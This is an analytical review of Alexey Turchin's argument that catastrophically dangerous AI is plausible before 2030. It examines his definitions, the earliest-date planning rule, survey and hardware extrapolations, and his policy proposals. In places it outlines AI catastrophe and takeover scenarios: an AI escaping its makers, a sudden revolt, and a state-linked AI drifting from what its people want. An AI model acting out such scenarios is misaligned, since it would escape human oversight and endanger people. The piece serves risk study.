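# Turchin's argument that catastrophically dangerous AI is plausible before 2030

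## The paper, its three versions and what it means by dangerous AI

Alexey Turchin's article *Assessing the future plausibility of catastrophically dangerous AI*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, argues that AI able to cause a global catastrophe could plausibly arrive within a decade or two, and that safety planning should start from that early date. Turchin thinks this is a better basis for planning than the median date forecasters usually give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that humans can do. The median is the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. In surveys from the 2010s, it tended to fall around the middle of the century or later, which made the dangers of AGI seem decades away.

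Turchin, who wrote the article at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, works on global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could do immense damage to humanity as a whole. A year earlier Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, had listed several dozen ways in which AI could kill everyone or end civilization. They sorted these by how capable the AI is and by whose actions bring the disaster about. The list starts with narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task only, and ends with machines that rule the planet. Turchin and Denkenberger left the exact timing of each danger aside. The 2019 article takes up the timing, and its argument has four steps:

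1. Some AI would be powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. Turchin calls it dangerous AI, and it need not be AGI.
2. Safety planning should aim at the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI, when its cumulative chance reaches a low threshold such as 5% or 10%.
3. Several methods, among them expert polls, trends in hardware and neural networks, and extrapolations of long-run history, put that date within a decade or two.
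4. Preparation is therefore urgent, even if dangerous AI turns out to arrive much later.

Turchin argues that dangerous AI is plausible before 2030, not that it will probably exist by then or that a catastrophe will have happened. Showing that it will probably not exist by 2030 therefore does not refute him. However, the first step of his argument is disputed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe the plausibility of AI surpassing human control as highly contested. Turchin spends little space defending this step in the article and refers readers to the earlier classification.

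### Three versions, three dates

The argument exists in three versions, and the date moves between them. In 2018 Turchin posted a draft for comment on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Predictions of the Near-Term Global Catastrophic Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It was the boldest of the three. Neural networks were doubling in performance and size every year, Turchin wrote, and the trend pointed to roughly human-level performance in four to six years, around 2022–24. Near-human AI would then speed up AI development itself, so that some form of superintelligence might appear before 2030. (Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually every domain.)

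Turchin asked the forum for a catchier title and suggested "Dangerous AI timing: after 2022 but before 2030". A commenter found that awkward and offered "Catastrophically dangerous AI is plausible before 2030". Turchin called this a good point, but the article came out in *Futures* with no year in its title.

The 2019 version is vaguer in other places too. Turchin puts the earliest timing of dangerous AI "in the coming 10–20 years" in the abstract, but writes in the conclusion that it could come "in the coming decade". Read literally and counted from 2019, the first window runs from 2029 to 2039, while the second ends in 2029. These quotations are from the manuscript that Turchin posted on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, and the journal's text may differ in places.

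In a note at the start of the 2021 revision, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin explained that the journal's reviewers had recommended removing concrete predictions of timing because they might prompt some states to pursue AI capabilities. By 2021 Turchin thought this hazard had passed, because states had already committed to AI and other people had published similar forecasts.

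This is only Turchin's account, but the manuscript supports it, because whoever removed the dates left traces of them. One sentence introduces "the following predictions" for near-human AI, but no list follows, only a remark that they converge in the coming decade. A summary table near the end still gives 2021, 2022 and 2025 as the earliest dates by various methods, and Turchin introduces it by saying that the methods agree on the 2020s. One row of the table rests on an analogy with the nuclear arms race, in which 2017 corresponds to 1939. The list of methods refers to a section explaining that analogy, but the manuscript has no such section; the 2021 revision does. If the worry was that a government might see an early date and start racing, the table still posed that risk.

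The revision restores the year and gives it a probability. Turchin now defines the earliest date as the point by which dangerous AI has a 10% chance of having arrived, and he puts that point before 2030. He admits that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021–22, have clearly failed, and moves the earliest time to about 2025. "Before 2030" adds a few years of error to that date. The phrase has therefore changed its meaning. In 2018 it was the time by which superintelligence might appear, after human-level AI in the early 2020s. In 2021 it means a 10% chance of AI that may fall well short of superintelligence, which is a much easier claim to defend.

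### What counts as dangerous

In the 2019 text, Turchin defines dangerous AI as "AI powerful enough to create global catastrophic risks". Such a system need not be AGI, be able to improve itself, or pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Turchin wanted to avoid the old disputes over whether a machine has general intelligence. This seems sensible, since a system could do enormous harm while philosophers still disagreed about what to call it.

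Kaj Sotala had taken much the same approach shortly before, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He observed that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the abilities needed to take over the world, and he considered an AI that had only those abilities. He called them crucial capabilities and named three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He also coined the term "major strategic advantage" for an AI with enough of an edge to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defined a catastrophe as ten million deaths or more. Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", applies to an AI that can achieve complete world domination.

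Turchin cites Sotala's idea as "major decisive advantage", which merges two separate terms. The slip matters because the 2019 manuscript does not specify how bad a catastrophe must be. Turchin and Denkenberger defined it as human extinction or the end of civilization, while Sotala set the threshold at ten million deaths. An AI might well reach the lower threshold years before the higher one, so the "earliest date" depends on a choice between them that Turchin never makes.

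The manuscript describes three kinds of AI system it would count as dangerous. The first can act on its own in the world, probably over the internet, and outperforms humans at most tasks. Turchin expects it to need a good model of the world and a command of human language, so he treats progress in those two areas as a sign of how close it is. The second is a narrow system that helps people do dangerous research, for instance in biotechnology, or makes existing military technology more effective. It needs no goals of its own because its users supply them. The third, which Turchin in 2019 called the most important, can start an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next. He saw a mild precursor in AutoML, Google's system for automating part of the design of machine-learning models.

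The abstract, as revised by 2021, no longer lists the self-improving system separately. Alongside the independent agent and the weapons designer, it adds a national state joined to an AI-based system of government. Turchin reasons that neural networks mostly stay near human-level intelligence because they learn from human data, but that intelligence is not the only source of power. An AI with access to a state's surveillance system does not have to guess what is going on. It need not escape from its makers if they keep supplying it with money and hardware, or build weapons if the state has already given it control of its arsenal. Such a system might slowly drift away from what its people want. Turchin favors this scenario because it requires neither self-improvement nor a sudden revolt by the AI, both of which he now calls less probable.

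Elsewhere in the revision, Turchin also defines dangerous AI as AI that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude, "thus making global catastrophe almost inevitable". A government AI that controls an old nuclear arsenal doesn't speed up the creation of weapons, so it is dangerous only by the 2019 definition. The 2019 wording is better because it alone covers every case Turchin wants to cover.

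How does dangerous AI differ from the other terms in use? AGI and superintelligence are both about how much a system can do compared with humans, and a system could be dangerous without being either. The closer relative is transformative AI, a term from Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. A more detailed definition lists three ways to qualify:

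- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labor, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that itself drives such a transition.

Karnofsky, like Turchin, wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities and still change the world. But transformative AI could turn out very well, while dangerous AI includes only the harmful kind. Turchin suggests that this could make dangerous AI the simpler notion. He has a point that transformative AI is hard to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, argues that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution"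 would even look like. Still, an economic transformation would show up in wages and output, so people could eventually agree that it had happened. The power to cause a catastrophe produces no such evidence until someone uses it, so two well-informed people could look at the same AI system in the same year and disagree about whether dangerous AI had arrived.

### The computational complexity of human extinction

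Turchin has an idea for settling such disagreements, which he calls the computational complexity of human extinction. It means how much problem-solving it would take to find a way to kill everyone, given existing tools. The abstract of the 2018 draft already relied on this idea. The 2019 manuscript mentions it only in a section heading and once in passing, without explaining it, so the explanation has to come from the 2021 revision.

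Turchin writes that killing everyone is in some sense a computational task of finding the simplest way to do it. The difficulty depends on the available tools. Writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early theorist of AI risk, assumed that only a superintelligence could do this, for example by inventing some dangerous new nanotechnology. Turchin replies that humans keep building powerful tools for their own reasons, and that each one leaves less for a would-be destroyer to work out, so the intelligence needed falls over time for both humans and machines.

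The rest of the argument follows from two trends. If C(t) is the problem-solving ability that the task demands in year t, and A(t) is the ability that the best AI can supply (the symbols are not Turchin's), then C falls as tools improve and A rises as AI improves. The danger begins in the first year in which A(t) ≥ C(t). In this model, even a complete halt in AI progress would not keep people safe forever, because C would keep falling toward A. If C fell below the human level, people could destroy themselves without AI's help, for example in an accidental nuclear war, which is Turchin's example.

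Turchin's argument resembles Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports as saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Unlike the joke, Turchin's argument has no units. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a problem by how the steps or memory it takes grow with the size of the input. Turchin specifies no input, counts no steps and gives no value for either curve in any year, so nobody can say when the curves cross or whether they already have.

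Better defenses would raise C, but Turchin considers only how it might fall. Sotala had already pointed out that the ability an attacker needs depends on the defenses it has to beat. For example, the level of biological attack that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. Whether attack or defense is gaining is an empirical question, and a list of new tools covers only the attacking side. C also varies with the attacker's position. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, whereas someone without that access would have far more to work out. Turchin's case of the AI-run state depends on this difference. The measure is also about extinction, while the definition of dangerous AI requires only a global catastrophe. An AI that could kill a hundred million people would meet the definition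 but might still be far from the crossing point.

If the curves do cross, a catastrophe becomes technically possible, but Turchin concedes that "the ability does not mean necessity". Somebody has to want the outcome, or a chain of accidents has to produce it, and he points out that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. That is hard to reconcile with "almost inevitable" in his second definition. He tries to reconcile them by arguing that if powerful AI is widely available, many people will have it, and sooner or later someone will put it to every possible use. This is a fair worry about a system anyone can download, but the argument is much weaker for one that a handful of governments or companies keep to themselves, such as his AI-run state.

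Because Turchin has no way to measure C, he has to estimate the arrival of something else. In the 2019 manuscript he says that the various kinds of dangerous AI cluster around roughly human-level AI, and proposes to measure the distance to them by AI's ability "to perform most human work". That is very nearly the definition of AGI. The concept of dangerous AI was supposed to free the argument from AGI, but Turchin ends up using AGI's measure for it, and the expert polls he uses are also about human-level AI.

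The substitution could make Turchin's dates too late or too early. If a narrow system can be catastrophic on its own, as he believes, then dangerous AI comes before near-human AI and his dates are too late. He also assumes that human-level AI will pose an existential risk as soon as it exists, but admits that it may take years to grow into a dangerous superintelligence. If it does take years, his dates are too early, unless a narrow system becomes dangerous first.

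## Why plan for the earliest plausible date instead of the median

Whichever kind of AI turns out to be dangerous first, people working on safety need a date to aim for, and Turchin thinks they usually choose the wrong one. Turchin compares their position to that of someone responsible for a bridge. The median date of its collapse is of little use to that person, who needs to know how soon the bridge could first fail. The argument behind the analogy is short:

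1. By definition, an event has a 50% chance of happening before its median date.
2. If a safety plan is ready only on the median date for AGI, there is therefore a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the plan does.
3. If unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, is catastrophic on arrival, then "we will be dead in 50 percent of cases".
4. The plan should therefore be ready much earlier, while the chance that AGI has arrived is still small.

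The third step, that an unprepared arrival ends in catastrophe, is the only doubtful one. Turchin hedges it himself because a superintelligence might have little to gain from killing people. But the conclusion holds under a weaker assumption. If only one unprepared arrival in five ended in catastrophe, planning for the median would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 50%. That would still be too high to accept, as it would be for a bridge.

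The analogy helps less with finding the early date, because engineers can study bridges that have already failed, while nobody has yet seen AGI arrive. Also, the earliest possible date for a collapse is technically today. Turchin runs into the same problem with AGI. He cites Adrian Kent's argument that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable, and calculates that AGI has about a 0.003% chance of arriving tomorrow. That risk is already too high by Kent's standard, but nobody could do anything about it by tomorrow.

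So Turchin needs a cutoff, which he sets at a 5% cumulative chance that powerful AI has arrived. He calls this the "minimum acceptable level of risk", a confusing name because 5% is the most risk he would accept without preparations in place. He doesn't explain why he chose 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

### Reading a date off the 2016 survey

To turn the rule into a date, Turchin needs a curve showing how the chance of AGI grows over time. He takes one from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), a survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. They mainly asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter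 standard than AGI, which only has to handle most intellectual tasks.

Some respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Others gave their probabilities for three fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years (by about 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by about 2061).

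Turchin treats the early part of this curve as a straight line that rises by 1.25 percentage points a year. His figures imply that the line starts from zero in 2017, so the chance of human-level AI by year y is 1.25% × (y − 2017).

| Year | Chance on the line | Turchin's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5% | 5% |
| 2022 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 2025 | 10% | none |
| 2027 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 16.25% | "almost 15" in one place, "around 16" in another |

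The line crosses the 5% threshold in 2021, only two years after the article came out. It also agrees with the one early point that Grace and colleagues report, a 10% chance by 2025. Turchin makes some small arithmetic errors that don't undermine the argument. "Almost 15" should be a little over 16, and the 2021 revision moves the 5% date to 2022 while still giving a 6.25% chance before 2022.

A bigger problem is that there is little evidence for the early part of the curve. No survey respondent gave a date for a 5% probability. The question about high-level machine intelligence included no probability below 10% and no date less than ten years away, so the 2021 date depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

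The wording of the question also made a large difference. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller set of results from the group that ran the survey, the median answer was 15 years away when the question asked for the year with a 10% chance. When it asked for the chance within 10 years, the median answer was 1%. Turchin's line gives 11.25% for that 10-year date.

Much of that gap comes from averaging. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, their average is about 10%, even though almost everyone thinks the event is very unlikely. Averaging is a reasonable way to combine forecasts when nobody knows who is right, and a rule about early danger shouldn't discard the people who expect it early. But a minority of respondents may account for most of the estimated early risk.

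Other versions of the question gave later dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every human job, which is logically much the same question, and their answers gave a 10% date 20 years away and a 50% date 122 years away. On the original question, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

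Turchin expects some readers to dismiss the early percentages as noise. He replies that this would be arbitrary and that taking the data at face value is more prudent. But the survey produced several early dates rather than one, which weakens his reply. On the 1% answer, the threshold would still be some way off in 2026.

The survey is also about human-level AI rather than dangerous AI, and the arrival of human-level AI is not itself a catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

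### How much preparation a low threshold justifies

Turchin doesn't keep to one threshold. He uses 5% when he sets out the rule, but in the 2021 revision he writes "the first few per cents" in the opening note and 10% in the abstract. On the survey line, 5% gives 2021 and 10% gives 2025. Both dates are before 2030, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the headline claim. However, the 5% threshold meant that preparations should have been in place almost at once, while 10% allowed several more years.

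The date also moves as time passes. In the revision, Turchin remarks that the estimate should take account of AGI not having appeared in 2021, but he doesn't do the calculation. The line had put 6.25% of the probability before 2022. Removing that portion and scaling up the rest gives a chance of arrival before 2030 of

(16.25 − 6.25) / (100 − 6.25) ≈ 10.7%.

This fits the revision's claim of 10% before 2030 quite well. But the new 5% date is late 2025, nearly five years later than the old one. As long as the line keeps its slope and AGI doesn't arrive, the 5% date will stay about four years ahead. Older polls that Turchin lists show a similar pattern. One from 2007 gave a 7% chance before 2020, and one from 2009 gave a 10% chance by 2020.

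Planning for the earliest plausible date isn't wrong just because that date keeps moving. People renew their fire insurance every year even if their house has never burned down. But following the rule then means staying ready permanently instead of preparing for a deadline, and someone has to decide how much readiness to pay for.

Turchin judges how much prevention AI needs mainly by comparing it with nuclear war. He cites an estimate of about 1% a year for a full-scale nuclear war, with a wide margin of error, and concludes that AI needs a comparable level of prevention. The nuclear figure is the chance of a catastrophe, so it isn't directly comparable to the line's similar 1.25% a year, which is the chance that a technology arrives.

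Multiplying 1.25% by the survey's 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome gives about 0.06% a year, one-sixteenth of the nuclear figure. This calculation is crude because it combines an average with a median and doesn't account for extinction being worse than a war with survivors. Still, it shows that Turchin's comparison works only if the arrival of AI is very likely to be catastrophic. He adds that the yearly chance of AI is growing quickly while the chance of nuclear war is constant, but on his straight line the chance that AI has arrived rises by the same amount every year.

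A low probability threshold for planning around early AI doesn't determine how to divide a budget between early and later dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend money on AI safety, distinguishes how likely each arrival date is from how much good the spending would do if AI arrived then, which it calls leverage. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 90% chance that it comes later. Money that helps only in the early case is the better choice only if it does more than nine times as much good there as it could in the later case. It might, because fewer people would have prepared for an early arrival, but many projects need more than a few years to produce anything useful.

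Turchin admits that early action can also do harm. He expects rushed attempts to ban AI to fail and to damage slower work on alignment, which he thinks offers the best overall chance of survival. This seriously qualifies his argument for urgency, and he gives no way to tell which early actions would do more good than harm.

### Plan B

Turchin concludes that there isn't enough time for "plan A", which is to develop a robust theory of AI safety and build it into the first AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on such theories, estimated that this would take a decade of mathematical research, and dangerous AI might arrive sooner. Turchin thinks there would be more room for ordinary work with existing institutions if AGI were one or two decades away.

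The survey line puts the chance of human-level AI before 2029 at 15%, so a theory finished that year would have an 85% chance of being ready in time, if the decade estimate was right and human-level AI was the thing to worry about. A 15% chance of being late is a strong reason to have a backup, but plan A is still worth pursuing.

Turchin considers his backup, "plan B", much less likely to work than plan A but better than nothing. It would control AI through international agreements and concentrate research in a few trusted centers. He also wants a simple version of safety theory that developers could use right away, ways to confine AI systems or limit their abilities, and more everyday safety work, perhaps starting with self-driving cars. These measures seem worth having even if AGI is far away, so they are easier to justify when its arrival date is uncertain.

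Other proposals are harder to combine. Turchin suggests a balance of power between a few national AIs, possibly a cold war between the United States and China, or a safety-minded project that would outperform everyone else in AGI research. Either could intensify the kind of race that international agreements are meant to slow. He also proposes using narrow AI for worldwide surveillance, but two years later he warned that a state that combined AI with mass surveillance could itself become a form of dangerous AI.

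Turchin suggests that an earlier arrival of AI might be beneficial, because perhaps only an advanced system of global control could prevent other disasters, such as the misuse of synthetic biology. If he is right, delaying AI would also lead to deaths, and a planner would have to weigh them.

The 2021 revision shortens the list. Turchin now says AI cannot be banned because it is seen as a weapon. He sees merit in only one idea, which is to concentrate AI research under the United Nations in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries run together. But a government that refuses a ban because it wants the weapon would have the same reason to keep its research at home.

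### How other researchers responded

The article seems to have attracted little published discussion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give it two short passages in their review for the journal *AI and Ethics*. They drew the 81 papers they reviewed from 233 records they found in two large academic databases in September 2024.

They cite Turchin's 5% threshold and the 5% chance of AGI within a few years as examples of what they see as a habit throughout this literature of treating complicated future events as calculable. In their view, the numbers make speculation look objective and precise, give the writers the status of experts, and put pressure on readers to act.

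They are right that a figure like 6.25% is too precise, since rewording the survey question could lower the answer to 1%, even for a later date. But they present the 5% chance as Turchin's own estimate, although he took it from other people's survey answers. They also quote his assumption that human-level AI would be dangerous immediately, but leave out the caveat in the same sentence.

The criticism weakens the planning rule less, because applying the rule requires only a rough idea of whether the early risk is negligible. Bareis and colleagues also provide some evidence that the rule was needed. Several of the papers they reviewed cited the Grace survey for its 50% date of 2061, the habit Turchin complained about.

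Turchin makes several of the necessary caveats. He uses "probability" to mean a degree of expectation based on the available information. He accepts that predicting AI is very difficult, and says that unexpected events make it unsafe to assume that current trends will last 10–20 years. Near the end of the 2019 manuscript, he concedes that it is hard to quantify either the probability of AI or the level at which people should start to worry. He therefore uses the "yellow level" instead of a number. It comes from a scale he had developed with Denkenberger, and marks risks significant enough to deserve attention. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly, but it leaves the planning rule without a date, because a planner can't calculate when a probability curve reaches the yellow level as they could for a threshold such as 5%.

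Before Turchin's article was published, Tobias Baumann argued in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) against the view that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. He put the chance at no more than 1–2%. Turchin cites him as putting it at less than 1%, which slightly overstates his skepticism.

Baumann's first reason was that progress looked too slow. If AGI were that close, he would have expected groundbreaking results all the time, but he saw nothing comparable in the two years after the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016. This argument looked weaker by 2021, when Turchin could point to GPT-3, a language model that he took as proof that powerful general-purpose AI was possible. Baumann also thought a sudden acceleration before AGI was unlikely, because technologies that already receive a lot of investment usually improve gradually.

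Baumann's argument about ignorance has held up better. Some people defend a 10% chance of AGI by saying that nobody knows enough to go lower. He replies that the same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe, a collapse of the financial system and so on, until some extraordinary event within the decade became almost certain. With twenty independent possibilities at 10% each, the chance of at least one would be 88%. So uncertainty alone can't raise the probability of AGI above Turchin's threshold.

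Under Turchin's rule, a probability of 1–2% would not require having preparations in place within the decade, so he and Baumann could agree on the rule and still disagree about what to do. The first commenter on Baumann's post, evidently Turchin because he links to Turchin's paper as his own work, defends the higher figure. He argues that the pace of progress in AI performance and hardware changed around 2012, and that many important measures were growing tenfold a year when he wrote.

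## The trends and models behind the date

Turchin and Baumann disagreed mainly about whether AI was improving fast enough to make an early date plausible. A survey can't settle that, because its respondents based their answers on the same progress. Turchin therefore also extrapolates trends in hardware and neural networks, fits curves to human history, and tries a statistical argument that uses almost no facts about AI.

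### Computing power

The hardware argument compares the computing power of computers and the brain, usually in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), where an operation is a calculation such as a multiplication. Turchin treats computing power as a stand-in for ability, so he expects AI with about as much of it as a brain to be able to do most of what people do. His main reason is that cheap graphics chips set off the neural network boom around 2012. He also points out that larger networks tend to perform better, as do animals with a larger cortex.

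Nobody knows how much computing power would match a brain. The estimates Turchin cites run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS. Because the range is so wide, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the price of matching a brain anywhere from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. Following his planning rule, Turchin picks a figure from the lowest 10% of the estimates, 10^16 FLOPS, or 10 petaflops.

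The figure of 10^16 FLOPS is the bottom of the band Turchin gives for the median, 1–30 × 10^16, not the low end of the full range. If the estimates lay evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the lowest 10% would end at about 4.5 × 10^14. The band is also shaky. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the page Turchin relies on, a nearly identical band comes from an estimate of how fast the brain moves information. Converting that to FLOPS only works if brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

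A lower minimum hardware requirement would have made no difference, because computers had already passed the higher one. Turchin calculates that in 2018 five NVIDIA DGX-2 machines, at $400,000 each, supplied 10 petaflops of deep-learning arithmetic for $2 million. Many startups could afford that. His summary table therefore gives the hardware date as "Now, as of 2017".

But a test that computers have already passed can't be used to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. Higher estimates of the brain's computing power do give future dates. Grace (2015) assumed that computing gets ten times cheaper every four years and found that hardware could compete with a $100-an-hour worker between 2027 and 2055 if matching a brain takes 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS. However, Turchin's rule is to use the low estimates, which don't give a future date.

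If matching the brain's arithmetic were enough, human-level AI should have existed by 2018. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that computers had already matched the brain at a similar cost, and took this as some evidence that hardware is not so important. Turchin likewise concludes that the remaining limit is algorithms. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He stresses that training such a system is a separate job from running it, and a much larger one. For example, AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games to teach itself the board game Go.

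Hardware still affects how fast researchers can find better algorithms. Turchin cites OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Much of this increase came from bigger budgets and specialized chips. He thought spending could grow another 100 to 1,000 times before it reached the size of the world hardware market. However, doubling every 3.5 months is about elevenfold growth a year, so spending alone could sustain that pace for only two or three years.

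### Neural networks

Turchin's simplest extrapolation is about size. A neural network learns by adjusting numbers called parameters, which he treats as roughly equivalent to synapses, the connections between neurons in the brain. A Google network that learned to recognize cats had one billion parameters in 2012, and by 2016 Google had a network with about 130 billion. Turchin calls this 100-fold growth in five years. An adult brain has 100–500 trillion synapses, so the largest network would have to grow about 770-fold to reach the lower figure. At the same rate that would take

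5 × log(770) / log(100) ≈ 7.2 years,

which gives 2023 or 2024. Turchin says around 2024. Reaching 500 trillion would take less than two years more, so the uncertainty about synapses hardly matters.

The starting point matters much more. It comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which describes networks made of thousands of small "experts" and a gate that sends each word to only a few of them. Turchin believed that Google was using the largest of these networks for Google Translate, but the paper's translation models had at most 8.7 billion parameters. The largest network, with 137 billion, was an experimental language model, and it did worse than a version half its size.

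If networks start from 8.7 billion parameters and grow at Turchin's rate, the date moves to 2026. But his growth rate depends on the larger figure. If networks had grown only from 1 billion to 8.7 billion parameters in five years, they would not reach the size of a brain until the late 2030s. A count of parameters may also mean little. The experimental model did only about 8 million multiply-and-add steps per word, so almost all of its parameters were idle at any moment.

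It's also unclear whether a parameter is equivalent to a synapse. Carlsmith allows between one and a hundred operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, but says modeling every synapse might be unnecessary. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, compares a single neuron to an entire convolutional network, the kind that recognizes images. He concludes that a technological singularity, when progress becomes too fast to predict, is unlikely this century. If he is right about neurons, Turchin's count greatly underestimates the number of parameters needed to match a brain.

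Turchin also extrapolates test scores. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the error rate fell from 27% in 2011 to 5% in 2015, about the human level, and to 1.5% by the end of 2017. Machine translation improved more slowly. The best English-to-French score on BLEU, which compares machine translations with human ones, rose from 37 in 2014 to 41 in 2017. Turchin estimated that professional translators would score 50 and expected machines to match them in 2023. By 2021 the best score had reached 46, almost exactly on schedule.

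So the trend in scores was a decent guide to later scores but a worse one to general ability. Turchin reports that the best system in 2018 scored 95 on a Stanford reading test, compared with 91 for the average person, yet he also says that machines still processed language less well than people. In image recognition, too, Carlsmith notes that networks with roughly human accuracy can still fail on images that people classify easily, and that the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

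Turchin also estimates when image collections would match the visual experience of a childhood, which he puts at 100,000 hours of video, or about 10 billion frames. That overstates what a child sees, because 12 years contain only about 105,000 hours, including sleep. The largest collection had 375 million images, and collections were doubling every eight months, so they would reach 10 billion in 2021–22. He also extrapolates from a study of how accuracy improves with more images, and gets near-perfect recognition at 100 billion. He calls the two numbers "surprisingly similar", although the second is ten times the first.

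By 2021 the main evidence was language models, and the revision contains several dates that don't agree:

- If language models kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach 100 trillion parameters by 2024.
- Image-recognition networks had grown much more slowly, and Turchin puts them at that size in the mid-2030s.
- The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that human-level performance would take about 2.2 million times more computation than current models. If computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, this would take until 2027, which Branwen himself called a little unlikely.
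- Turchin objects that so much computation would cost over a trillion dollars at current prices, and expects it to become affordable only in the 2030s.

The cost objection is good, but it contradicts Turchin's conclusion, in the same revision, that the main limit is algorithms rather than hardware.

A spread of dates from 2024 to the mid-2030s is compatible with Turchin's claim of a 10% chance. If there is a one-in-three chance that the faster trends continue, and a one-in-three chance that a network of the resulting size would be dangerous, the combined chance is about 11%. The trends therefore make Turchin's figure reasonable if one accepts something like the second estimate, which is a judgment that can't be derived from trends in size or test scores.

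### Accelerating history

Turchin next considers the pace of history as a whole. Money at compound interest grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals without ever becoming infinite. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the trend has to break before then. Turchin takes the date as a sign of when AI will transform the world.

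The best-known example is a hyperbolic curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to two thousand years of population growth in 1960. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve stopped fitting in the 1960s because people can't reproduce that fast. Turchin knows this and suggests counting computers along with people, since their combined number is still growing quickly. But that is a new curve, and there is no reason to expect it to reach infinity on the same date.

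The physicist Alexander Panov used turning points in the history of life and civilization instead, and found that each interval between them was 2.67 times shorter than the last. If the latest interval lasted d years, all the remaining ones add up to

d/2.67 + d/2.67² + d/2.67³ + … = d/1.67,

so the series ends d/1.67 years after the latest event. Panov's own fit to the whole series ended in 2004, give or take 15 years. Turchin extrapolates from the last two events instead, which makes the answer depend heavily on which two he picks. The table adds a pair that he doesn't use, 1950 and 1991.

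| Last two turning points | Interval in years | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 and 1950 | 120 | 2021.9 |
| 1950 and 1991 | 41 | 2015.6 |
| 1991 and 2012 | 21 | 2024.6 |

The first pair marks two industrial revolutions. Extrapolating from it gives further turning points in 1994 and 2011. Turchin saw that these fell close to the end of the Cold War and the start of the neural network boom, and replaced them with 1991 and 2012 as the real dates. With no rule for what counts as a turning point, it's easy to find something important near any year. The corrected series predicted new revolutions in 2020 and 2023. In the revision, Turchin mentions the Covid pandemic for 2020 but sees no other sign that history was speeding up by the end of 2021.

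The last two forecasts Turchin uses are by the writer Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is a personal judgment rather than a fitted curve. Schmidhuber extrapolated from historical events to get 2040, which Turchin updates to 2036 without showing how. Turchin then averages the forecasts to get 2030 for the singularity and 2025 for human-level AI, though the second average uses only two numbers, 2021 and 2030.

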